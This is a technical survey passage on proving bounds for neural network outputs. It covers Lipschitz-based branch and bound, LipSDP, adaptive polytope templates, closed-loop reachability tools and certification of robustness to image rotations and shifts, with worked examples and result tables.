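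Poor samples may tilt this box badly, but they can't make it unsound, because an offset d ≥ ρ(c) is valid for any direction c. The samples determine c, and the Lipschitz search proves d over the whole previous enclosure. If that enclosure contains every state the system can be in, so does the next one, and the argument repeats at each step. A badly tilted box is larger than it needs to be, so the next step starts from a larger set. Each face is within ε of the farthest state reachable from the previous enclosure, but that state may be well beyond those the real system reaches.

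PCA finds directions of spread, which may not be the directions needed for a proof. In the small network, changing the sign of x₂ changes the sign of y₂ and leaves y₁ unchanged, so with many uniform samples the two outputs are uncorrelated. PCA then returns the coordinate axes, which give the ordinary box of area 8. This box can't prove y₁ > y₂, even with exact offsets.

In their first test, Entesari and colleagues use a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the position a robotic arm reaches from its two joint angles, each between 60 and 120 degrees. They plot two enclosures of the network's outputs, one with four PCA directions and one with 60 evenly spaced directions. Four faces can only make a rectangle, while 60 faces, set 6 degrees apart, can follow a curved outline closely. Around a disc, the corners of a 60-sided enclosure would lie 0.14% farther from the centre than the disc's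 edge, compared with 41% for a four-sided one. Using 60 directions also requires 15 times as many Lipschitz constants and searches.

### Proving the Lipschitz constant

The proof requires L to be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Samples can't provide one, because the steepest slope between sampled points is only a lower bound on that constant, just as a sampled output is only a lower bound on an offset.

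An earlier tool, DeepGO, estimates the Lipschitz constant L from samples, so its bounds are not proved. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, run a similar search and update L to the steepest slope seen so far, multiplied by a factor above 1. They argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but the program stops after finitely many samples, when the estimate may still be too low. For example, if a network computes |x| on [−1, 1], both endpoints give 1, so the slope between them is 0, and from these two samples the rule would put the minimum at 1 when it is really 0. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, use the same rule for networks whose weights they can't see. Both searches would be sound with a proven L.

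The simplest proven L is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, which is usually far too large for deep networks. ReachLipBnB instead uses LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019). To see how it works, take any two inputs and write Δ for the change in a quantity from one to the other. When a ReLU's input a changes, its output h changes in the same direction and by no more, so Δh(Δa − Δh) ≥ 0. For y₁ in the small network, multiplying out shows that

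4‖Δx‖² − (Δy₁)² = 4Δh₁(Δa₁ − Δh₁) + 4Δh₂(Δa₂ − Δh₂) + 2(Δa₁ − Δh₁)² + 2(Δa₂ − Δh₂)² + (Δh₁ − Δh₂)².

No term on the right can be negative, so |Δy₁| ≤ 2‖Δx‖, which proves L = 2. The multipliers on the two ReLU inequalities are both 4. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the smallest L while keeping the remaining terms a sum of squares. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Biases don't affect the bound because they cancel in the differences.

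When the network f is a controller, the next state is Ax + Bf(x). Entesari and colleagues extend LipSDP to bound the Lipschitz constant of this sum directly. Suppose the next state is x − ReLU(x). Each term has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so bounding the terms separately and adding the bounds gives 2. But the sum equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true constant is 1, which the extended LipSDP also gives.

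One version of LipSDP, proposed by Fazlyab and colleagues, isn't sound. It adds an inequality for every pair of neurons, which assumes that when the difference between their inputs falls, the difference between their outputs doesn't rise. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to 0. The difference between their inputs falls by 1, but the difference between their outputs rises by 1, which violates the inequality. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using one multiplier per neuron and none for pairs. ReachLipBnB does the same, so the error doesn't affect it.

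*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative available with polynomial running time, but they are still hard to compute for large networks. With one multiplier per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for a layer of 3,000. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single large matrix condition with several smaller ones without losing accuracy.

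*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a Lipschitz bound by solving one small problem per layer, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. The bound also depends on the size of the input region. On a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a bound of 3 × 10¹⁰. The *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* bound falls to nearly 0.0015, the slope at the region's centre, as the region shrinks. ReachLipBnB computes its Lipschitz bound L once, for the full input box, and reuses it on every piece. Recomputing L on small pieces with a fast method like *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* might greatly reduce the amount of splitting.

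A solver works with rounded numbers, so it can return multipliers that don't quite satisfy the matrix condition, in which case L may be too small. Xu and Sivaranjani's program also tests the condition and switches to an explicit formula if the test fails. Entesari and colleagues don't describe such a check.

### The double integrator

The double integrator is a standard test system in control. It models an object on a line, described by its position and speed, with a controller that sets its acceleration. Entesari and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons to imitate a controller that re-plans at every step. They then enclosed the object's possible states at each of five steps in a polygon with four faces. The table gives averages over 100 runs. "Look-ahead" means cutting each piece into four when computing its bound. The last two columns are for a second network,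 trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

| ε | Branches | Time | Branches, look-ahead | Time, look-ahead | Branches, smaller L | Time, smaller L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 0.99 s | 500 | 1.06 s | 200 | 0.95 s |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 1.20 s | 2,300 | 1.57 s | 1,500 | 1.06 s |
| 0.001 | 8,800 | 1.52 s | 5,200 | 2.38 s | 2,900 | 1.23 s |

Reach-LP, which uses linear relaxations, took 0.89 seconds on this system, and Reach-SDP, which solves semidefinite programs to find the faces, took 2.01 seconds. ReachLipBnB is therefore no faster than Reach-LP here, but the user can set its tolerance.

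Making ε a hundred times smaller multiplied the branches by eight but added only about half a second. Each extra thousand branches took about 0.07 seconds, so the 1,100 branches in the first row account for less than a tenth of a second. The semidefinite programs, which don't depend on ε, probably took most of the remaining 0.9 seconds. This would also explain why the second network took only 19% less time at ε = 0.001 with a third as many branches. A smaller L should help more on a harder problem, where splitting takes most of the time. But the second network is a different controller, and Entesari and colleagues don't report whether it controls the object as well as the first.

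Look-ahead roughly halves the branches but makes every run slower, so its main use is to save memory.

### Why this fails with many inputs

Splitting alone guarantees a tolerance ε only if every piece has a half-diagonal of at most ε/L. If each of n inputs ranges over [−1, 1], with L = 2 and ε = 0.1, equal boxes must have sides no longer than 0.1/√n. That takes 841 boxes for two inputs, about 14 billion for six, and about 10¹⁸ for ten. Discarding pieces early lowers these numbers, often by a lot, but any region where the output stays close to its maximum still needs fine pieces in every dimension.

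For an image with 3,072 pixel values, each free to change by 2/255, the corners of the input box are 0.43 from the centre, 55 times farther than any single value can move. The bound has to allow for the output rising at its fastest rate over that whole distance. Entesari and colleagues designed ReachLipBnB for few inputs with wide ranges. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same limit for DeepGO, which can handle very large networks but only when few inputs vary.

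### Using the slope at the centre

The Lipschitz bound assumes that the output may climb at its fastest rate away from the centre of every piece, even where the network is nearly flat. Sharifi and Fazlyab, two of the three people behind ReachLipBnB, remove part of this waste in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*. Their method computes the gradient g of c·f at the centre, which gives the slope in each input. It also needs an upper bound M on the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which limits how quickly the gradient can change. If each input is within δ of the centre, Taylor's theorem gives

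c·f(x) ≤ c·f(m) + δ(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + ½Mr².

For example, the largest value of tanh on [0.9, 1.1] is 0.800. The Lipschitz bound with L = 1 is 0.862, while the new bound is 0.807. The new bound exceeds the true maximum by at most Mr², so halving all the sides of a piece cuts this limit to a quarter but only halves the term Lr in the Lipschitz bound. On large pieces the Lipschitz bound can be smaller, so the program computes both and keeps the smaller one. A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the new bound only covers networks with smooth activation functions.

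The bound on the Hessian combines Lipschitz constants for different parts of the network. To compute these quickly, without a semidefinite program, Sharifi and Fazlyab split each activation function into a straight line and a remainder with a smaller slope. For one hidden layer with activation slopes between 0 and 1, this gives the average of ‖W₂W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, which is never larger than the usual bound, ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

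On the double integrator with a tanh controller and ε = 0.01, the new method reduced the number of branches from 1,900 to 600 and the time from 0.95 to 0.4 seconds. The branch counts are the fairer comparison, because the older method's time includes running LipSDP, which took 0.8 seconds in another test on this system. In that test, using LipSDP inside the new method saved only about 40 branches out of 670 and raised the total time from 0.53 to 1.36 seconds. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, LipSDP's tighter Lipschitz constants helped more, halving the total time.

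Sharifi and Fazlyab also ran the same search for one step with CROWN's linear relaxation. It met the tolerance with one branch per face, compared with 3.5 for the new method, but took 3.3 seconds instead of 0.04. Since the controller has only 20 hidden neurons, most of that time is probably software overhead. The branch counts are good evidence that CROWN's bounds were tighter here, but the running times tell us little about which method would be faster on a larger network.

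Depth is a more serious problem for the new method. On random tanh networks with two inputs, it took 0.05 seconds to enclose the outputs with 16 faces for one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds for two and 47.5 seconds for three. Polynomial zonotopes took 0.17 seconds for three layers. The bounds on L and M multiply estimates from successive layers, so the slack in those estimates also multiplies, and the search must use smaller pieces to compensate.

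## Directions taken from the network's weights: adaptive polytopes

ReachLipBnB fits its face directions to simulated states and computes each enclosure from the previous one, so any slack at one step enlarges the starting set for the next. Entesari and Fazlyab, who co-developed ReachLipBnB, later proposed an adaptive polytope method that computes the directions from the network's weights, without samples, and bounds every face over the initial states instead of the previous enclosure.

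### How slack compounds in a feedback loop

When a network f steers a system, the next state is F(x) = Ax + Bf(x) + e, where A describes how the system moves by itself, B describes how the controls act on it, and e is a constant. The usual method is to enclose F(X₀) in a set X₁, then enclose F(X₁) in a set X₂, and so on. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) builds its reachable sets this way, bounding each coordinate at each step. These sets are all sound, but the wrapping effect can make them looser at every step.

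Keeping the template's directions fixed can make a stable system look unstable. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth, so that every trajectory converges to the origin. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide, so the computed box grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 per step. After eight steps, the real square has made a full turn and has 0.17 times its original width. The box has 2.68 times the original width, which is 16 times too wide. Every face already touches the set it encloses, so the offsets can't be tightened. If the four faces rotated with the square, the enclosure would be exact at every step.

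Boxes passed from layer to layer inside a single network have the same problem. To counter it, Khalife and colleagues enclose the hidden values in polytopes and use these to narrow the neuron ranges. The user can choose the polytopes' directions for each layer. Computing the polytopes requires solving semidefinite programs, but a branch-and-bound verifier only has to do this once, since bounds for the whole input set also hold on every piece of it.

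### Carrying faces through a layer

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b on a polytope Cx ≤ d. If W is invertible, then x = W⁻¹(y − b), and substituting this gives

CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b.

The image is therefore a polytope whose face directions are the rows of CW⁻¹. For layers whose input and output sizes differ, Entesari and Fazlyab use CW⁺ instead, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse to non-square matrices.

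If the layer has more outputs than inputs, its outputs lie on a lower-dimensional flat, and the rows of CW⁺ don't bound the polytope in directions perpendicular to that flat. For example, y = (x, x) with x in [−1, 1] is a line segment in the plane. CW⁺ gives the directions ±(1, 1), which bound the segment's ends but leave an infinite strip. The method adds ±u for each direction u perpendicular to the flat, here ±(1, −1), and the four constraints together describe the segment exactly. This works for any such layer whose weight matrix has full rank.

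If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, many inputs share the same output. General methods for finding the exact faces take doubly exponential time, so Entesari and Fazlyab keep CW⁺ as a heuristic, but it can miss every correct direction. For example, the layer y₁ = x₁ + x₃, y₂ = x₂ + x₃ maps the cube with each xᵢ in [−1, 1] to a hexagon of area 12 with faces in the directions ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, −1). The heuristic returns ±(2, −1), ±(−1, 2) and ±(1, 1), none of which is a face direction of the hexagon. Even with exact offsets, these six faces enclose an area of 16, the same as an ordinary box with four faces.

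A ReLU can cut the set off at zero in any coordinate, so after each ReLU layer the method adds the direction −eᵢ for every neuron i, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. At the end, it removes near-duplicates by dropping one of two directions if the cosine of the angle between them exceeds a threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab set this threshold to 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees.

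### The small network's triangle

In the small network, both layers have the weight matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its inverse is W/2. Up to scaling, which doesn't affect a direction, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the directions of the input box, ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 1).
2. The first layer turns them into ±(1, 1) and ±(1, −1). These are the faces of the diamond that contains the neurons' inputs.
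3. The ReLUs add (−1, 0) and (0, −1).
4. The last layer turns ±(1, 1) into ±(1, 0) and ±(1, −1) into ±(0, 1). It turns (−1, 0) into (−1, −1), and (0, −1) into (−1, 1).

The printed algorithm also adds −e₁ and −e₂ after the last layer, although no ReLU follows it. Here both duplicate directions already on the list, so six distinct directions remain.

The exact output triangle has faces in the directions (1, 0), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), all of which are among the six. With exact offsets, the enclosure is therefore the triangle, with area 4, and the other three faces only touch its corners. The face needed to prove robustness, (−1, 1), comes from the constraint h₂ ≥ 0 that the ReLU step added. Principal component analysis did not find this direction and returned a box of area 8.

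The octagon template has two more directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are redundant when the offsets are exact but not when they are loose. With unsplit DeepPoly bounds, the six-sided polytope has an area of 8 and the octagon has an area of 7, because the octagon's extra faces cut two corners of slack off the six-sided polytope.

The algorithm uses only the weights and the input template, so it can't single out the neurons that matter. It adds −eᵢ even for a neuron that is always on, whose value the ReLU leaves unchanged.

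### Does the shape stay closed?

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the directions always give a bounded shape if each weight matrix has full rank. Suppose the faces in CW⁺ don't limit the shape along some direction v ≠ 0. Then CW⁺v ≤ 0, so the faces in C don't limit the input set along W⁺v. The input set is bounded, so W⁺v must be 0. If the layer has no more outputs than inputs, W⁺v can't be 0 because W has full rank. If it has more outputs than inputs, v must be perpendicular to the affine subspace that contains the outputs, and the added faces ±u limit the shape along every such direction. The ReLU step only adds faces, so it can't make the shape unbounded.

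The proof that the polytope is bounded does not account for the removal of near-duplicate directions, which can make it unbounded. For example, three faces with normals at 0, 175 and 185 degrees enclose a long thin triangle. The last two normals have a cosine similarity of 0.985, so the algorithm drops one of them and the triangle becomes unbounded. The result is still sound, and adding the directions of a box makes it bounded again. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest the same remedy for systems where neither A nor B has full rank.

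### One network for all the time steps

Better directions reduce the wrapping effect but don't remove it, since each enclosure would still contain some unreachable states. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore compute every enclosure directly from the original box instead of from an earlier enclosure. They treat k applications of F as a single deeper network, so the offset in direction c after k steps is the maximum of c·F(F(…F(x))) over that box. This method, called unrolling, comes from *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022).

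A loose face at step 3 now has no effect on step 4, and a user who needs only the last enclosure can skip the earlier offsets. Since a fixed safety limit already determines which direction to bound, the adaptive template is useful mainly when the shape of the set matters, for example to check it later against obstacles whose positions aren't known yet.

Unrolling makes the network deeper, and the relaxation error accumulates through the unrolled layers. Entesari and Fazlyab bound each face with DeepPoly and split the initial box as ReachLipBnB does; only the splitting reduces this error. Unrolling doesn't always give tighter bounds than going step by step, and Chen and colleagues work out the conditions under which it does.

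The way the method encodes the term Ax makes its bounds looser than necessary. Ax bypasses the controller's layers, but DeepPoly requires a plain sequence of layers, so the method carries each state variable through them as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This identity is exact, but its relaxation isn't when x can have either sign. For example, suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the controller contributes exactly −0.9x. The next state is then 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. DeepPoly replaces the carried x with the upper bound 0.5x + 0.5, so its bound on the next state is 0.5 − 0.4x, which can reach 0.9. Splitting the interval at x = 0 removes this slack. Newer bound-propagation libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which the α,β-CROWN tutorial uses, work on general computation graphs and don't need the conversion.

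### The double integrator and the quadrotor

Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with ReachLipBnB and with two versions of Reach-LP, the linear-relaxation method from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021). One version splits the input box uniformly, and the other uses simulations to choose where to split. The 2021 paper reports that Reach-LP with splitting produced reachable sets five times tighter than those of Reach-SDP, a semidefinite method without splitting, in 1/150 of the time.

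The double integrator ran for five steps. The quadrotor model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, and ran for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds.

| System | Method | Faces computed | Total time | Time per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Guided Reach-LP | 20 | 0.82 s | 0.04 s |
| Double integrator | ReachLipBnB | 20 | 1.8 s | 0.09 s |
| Double integrator | Adaptive polytopes | 60 | 3.18 s | 0.05 s |
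| Double integrator | Uniform Reach-LP | 20 | 4.85 s | 0.24 s |
| Quadrotor | Guided Reach-LP | 144 | 18.8 s | 0.13 s |
| Quadrotor | Adaptive polytopes | 426 | 213.67 s | 0.50 s |
| Quadrotor | ReachLipBnB | 192 | 2,170 s | 11.3 s |
| Quadrotor | Uniform Reach-LP | – | stopped after 27 hours | – |

On the quadrotor, the new method computed more than twice as many faces as ReachLipBnB in a tenth of the time, so DeepPoly's bounds clearly outperformed Lipschitz bounds. The unrolled quadrotor network has 24 hidden layers of 44 neurons each, 12 of which carry the state variables. However, the initial box is narrow, with each velocity varying by only 0.0001 either way, so most of the splitting was probably on the three positions.

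For the double integrator, Entesari and Fazlyab plot enclosures that they describe as much tighter than the others, with the gap widening at later steps. For the quadrotor, they plot two of the six state variables and call the sets tight after 12 steps. They report no areas or volumes, so the paper does not show whether taking 11 times as long as guided Reach-LP made the sets half the size or only slightly smaller.

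We also can't tell from the plots how much of the effect comes from the directions and how much from unrolling, because the method changes both at once. I expect the weights to contribute nothing to the directions on the double integrator.

 

The controller there outputs a single number, so every direction carried through the network becomes +1 or −1, whatever the weights are. B maps these to the same pair of directions each time, so any adaptation on that system comes from A and B. The quadrotor's controller has three outputs, so its weights can affect the directions. The paper doesn't test a plain box on the unrolled network, which would show how much the directions help.

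### Closed-loop verifiers in 2026

Entesari and Fazlyab's method requires a system whose own motion is linear, but many systems are nonlinear. A car's position, for instance, changes with its speed times the cosine of its heading. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) handles such terms with a tool called OvertPoly, which encloses each one between piecewise-linear bounds and encodes these bounds in a MILP together with the network. OvertPoly can put a box around the states after every step, or unroll several steps into one MILP. Unrolling avoids the slack from the intermediate boxes, but the MILPs soon become too large to solve.

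Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, shorten the forward analysis by meeting it from the other end. For a 50-step car model they compute 47 steps forwards, in blocks of at most ten with a new box after each, and three steps backwards:

- To prove that the car reaches its goal, they compute a set of states from which it is certain to arrive three steps later, and check that the forward enclosure lies inside it.
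- To prove that it avoids a bad region, they enclose all the states from which it might enter that region within three steps, and check that the last forward enclosure doesn't touch them. The earlier forward enclosures must also avoid the region itself.

The goal proof can't use an ordinary enclosure, because its set must not be too large. FABRIC's best-performing method finds a suitable set by sampling. It draws points, keeps those whose proven successors all lie in the target, and fits a large box inside the convex hull of the kept points. A forward analysis of the whole box must then prove that every state in it reaches the target. If the proof fails, the method tries again with a smaller region.

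These are the times for the largest controllers, with twice as many neurons as the competition networks they imitate:

| System | States | Steps | Forward only, both proofs | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle, a simple car | 4 | 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

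One forward run decides both properties, so its time is fairly compared with the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast on the car, but took twice as long on attitude control and almost eight times as long on the cart.

*Closing the Loop* replaces the MILPs with linear relaxations that run on a GPU. Its tool, CLIPPER, bounds the network and the motion together over the whole horizon when step-by-step boxes are too loose. It can also split a state variable's range at a later time step, not only at the start. With 96 pieces, splitting this way gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial box alone.

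The tests cover 12 tasks from a 2025 competition for neural controllers, converted to discrete time steps. CORA, the strongest competing tool, encloses the states in zonotopes.

| Task | States | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | unsupported | inconclusive |
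| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 3,941 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | unsupported | 265.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |

CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 tasks and CORA solved eight. Four of the 12 properties are false, for which "solved" means only that the tool finished computing its sets. Of the eight true properties, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five.

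CORA had the smallest final set on six tasks and CLIPPER on two. The wrapping effect probably explains where CORA did better. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, and in the car and navigation tasks the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. *Closing the Loop* leaves richer shapes to future work, and polytopes whose faces turn with the set would be an obvious candidate.

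Directions taken from the controller's weights might add little on these tasks, because the controllers contribute little of the error. CLIPPER can split neurons, but it never did, because splitting a state variable always had a larger estimated improvement under its selection rule. The first pass found only seven unstable neurons in the car's 500-neuron controller, whereas Entesari and Fazlyab's rule would add a direction for each of the 500 before removing near-duplicates.

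CLIPPER was less effective on a larger network. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak study a car that brakes for an obstacle using camera images, with a generator network standing in for the camera. They divide the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and unroll up to three control steps into one network. This left 3,868 cells neither proved safe nor refuted. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but a short argument about braking distances settles 1,105 of those without analyzing the network. Bounding the network therefore settled only 11 more cells, and 2,752 remain undecided.

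## Bounds fitted to samples and then proved: image rotations and activation functions

ReachLipBnB takes the direction of each face from samples and then proves its offset. Other methods apply the same two stages to parts of the problem, such as the set of input images or the network's activation functions. A program first fits a bound to finitely many sampled points. An optimiser then checks the bound everywhere between the samples, and either shifts it until it holds or rejects it.

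Take the function θ² for θ between 0 and 1, and look for a straight line that stays below it. At the samples 0, 0.5 and 1, the line θ/2 equals 0, 0.25 and 0.5, while the function equals 0, 0.25 and 1. The line therefore lies on or below all three samples. But at θ = 0.25 the line is at 0.125 and the function only at 0.0625. This violation of 0.0625 is the largest on the interval, so lowering the line by that amount makes it sound:

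θ² − (θ/2 − 0.0625) = (θ − 0.25)² ≥ 0.

The line θ − 0.25 has the same average gap at the three samples and needs no correction. Its average height over the whole interval is 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for the corrected line. An unlucky fit can therefore loosen the final bound, but the second stage keeps it sound.

For a more complicated function, Lipschitz branch and bound can limit the violation, as it does for ReachLipBnB's offsets.

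### Enclosing every rotation of an image

Most of the robustness proofs so far let each pixel change slightly and independently. A rotation can change many pixels by a lot, but all of them depend on one angle θ. To rotate an image, a program finds where each new pixel came from in the original and blends the four nearest original pixels. Each pixel value is a complicated but known function of θ, and the rotated images form a curve in the space of all images.

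A box around this curve gives each pixel its own range and ignores that all the pixels depend on the same θ. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) instead bounds each pixel between two linear functions of θ. Together with the limits on θ, these bounds form a polytope that encloses the network's input images, not its outputs. This polytope still affects where the faces of the output polytope lie, because a verifier has to bound the outputs for every input it contains, including images that no rotation produces.

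The small network shows how much this can matter. Suppose its inputs are x₁ = θ and x₂ = θ², with θ in [0, 1], and we want an upper bound on y₁ − y₂ = 2h₂ + 0.5, where h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A box allows x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives a bound of 2.5. The corrected line x₂ ≥ θ/2 − 0.0625 limits x₁ − x₂ to 0.5625 and lowers the bound to 1.625. The better line x₂ ≥ θ − 0.25 limits x₁ − x₂ to 0.25 and lowers the bound to 1, the exact maximum.

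Balunović and colleagues' tool, DeepG, computes a lower bound for each pixel as follows:

1. Sample some angles, compute the pixel's value at each, and use a linear program to find the line below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Bound the line's largest violation over the whole range of angles, to within a tolerance ε.
3. Lower the line by that bound.

Upper bounds work the same way. In the paper's example, a handwritten digit is rotated by an angle θ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). Five samples of one pixel give the lower bound 1.07 − 0.9θ. This can't be sound, because it equals 1.07 at θ = 0 and no pixel value exceeds 1. The search finds a violation of 0.08, so the method lowers the line by that amount plus a tolerance of 0.02, which gives 0.97 − 0.9θ. The method also handles scaling, shearing, shifts and changes in brightness, alone or combined, by using several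 parameters instead of one.

Balunović and colleagues passed these enclosures to DeepPoly and compared them with boxes on 100 random test images per dataset. The percentages below exclude images that the network already misclassified. The attack tried 100 random transformations of each image.

| Dataset | Allowed change | Attack succeeded | Proved with boxes | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
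| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 2°, shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

An alternative is to relax each arithmetic operation in the transformation separately, as DeepPoly does with neurons. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this method proved robustness for 14% of images, while DeepG proved it for 90%. DeepG fits one bound to the whole transformation, which avoids the slack that builds up from one operation to the next.

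A more precise proof stage helped more than extra samples. For small rotations combined with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 proved 54.8% of images. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5%, while the time to compute the bounds rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 proved 98.2% but took 46.1 seconds.

On large networks, bounding the images takes much less time than verifying the network. For a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, computing DeepG's bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and running the verifier took 528 seconds. DeepG's bounds led to proofs for 91.1% of images, compared with 1.3% for boxes.

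### Two lines on each side

A single line fits a curved function poorly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the larger of two lines as the lower bound and the smaller of two lines as the upper bound. For θ² and the same three samples, the lower lines are θ/2 and 1.5θ − 0.5, and both must be lowered by 0.0625 to stay below the curve. The average gap between the lower bound and the curve is then 0.021, one-seventh of the 0.146 left by the corrected single line.

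The enclosure is still convex, so adding lines brings it closer to the convex hull of the pixel's curve, not to the curve itself. Batten and colleagues use two lines in their experiments and choose where to divide the range by finding the sample farthest from a single fitted line.

They tested the method on 50 MNIST images, enclosing the whole range of each transformation at once. The verifier was Venus, which uses a MILP, with a limit of 30 minutes. These are the results for a convolutional network:

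| Allowed change | Proved, one line | Proved, two lines | Average time, one line | Average time, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The second line adds constraints to the MILP but still saves time, because the tighter enclosure lets the solver finish more proofs before the time limit.

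The paper's counts of counterexamples are less reliable. On a small two-layer network with shearing, the single-line method reported 20% of images as proved and 80% as refuted, while the two-line method reported 26% and 74%. Both methods gave a result for every image, so they disagree on at least three images. Some of the counterexamples were probably points in the looser enclosure that no real shearing produces.

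The printed algorithm also omits a term needed for soundness. Its search finds the largest violation to within a tolerance ε, so the shift must be the value found plus ε, as in DeepG, but the algorithm returns only the value found. If the software does the same, a bound could be wrong by up to ε.

When Batten and colleagues repeated two of DeepG's tests with the range of transformations split into pieces, most of the improvement over DeepG came from the verifier. On the CIFAR-10 test with rotation and shearing, DeepG had verified 54.2% of images. The Venus verifier raised this to 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two lines. Batten and colleagues recommend improving the enclosure rather than splitting the range more finely, since each piece requires another run of the verifier.

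### Finer pieces on a GPU

Splitting is much more attractive when each piece takes little time. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) redesigns DeepG as Super-DeepG, which processes all pixels in parallel on a GPU and doesn't need a linear programming solver. The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, because otherwise it could be raised, so the program tries each sample in turn and calculates the best slope through it. For the proof stage, it replaces the adaptive search with a fixed grid of small intervals.

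The two cases in the printed rule for choosing the slope are swapped. A program that followed the rule would choose worse lines, but the proof stage would still correct them.

For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, with the range cut into 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG verified 86 of 100 images, while Batten and colleagues' two-line method verified 91. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG verified 98, every image the network classifies correctly. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28.3 seconds for the two-line method. DeepG also verified 98 with 1-degree pieces, but took 211 seconds per image. DeepG ran on an older CPU, so not all of Super-DeepG's 526-fold speedup over DeepG comes from the new algorithm.

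Cohen and colleagues found no major improvement from using more than ten samples per piece in these tests, even with pieces of 6 degrees. The fit was optional, because the proof stage could correct an arbitrary line, but fitting made the bounds significantly more precise.

Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, but with much lower success rates. The network classified 59 of 100 images correctly, and Super-DeepG proved 18 of those robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees. It split the rotation range into pieces of 0.02 degrees and took 3.73 seconds per image. FGV, a fast GPU tool that uses interval arithmetic, proved at most 10 before it ran out of memory.

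### Quadratic constraints and DeepSDP

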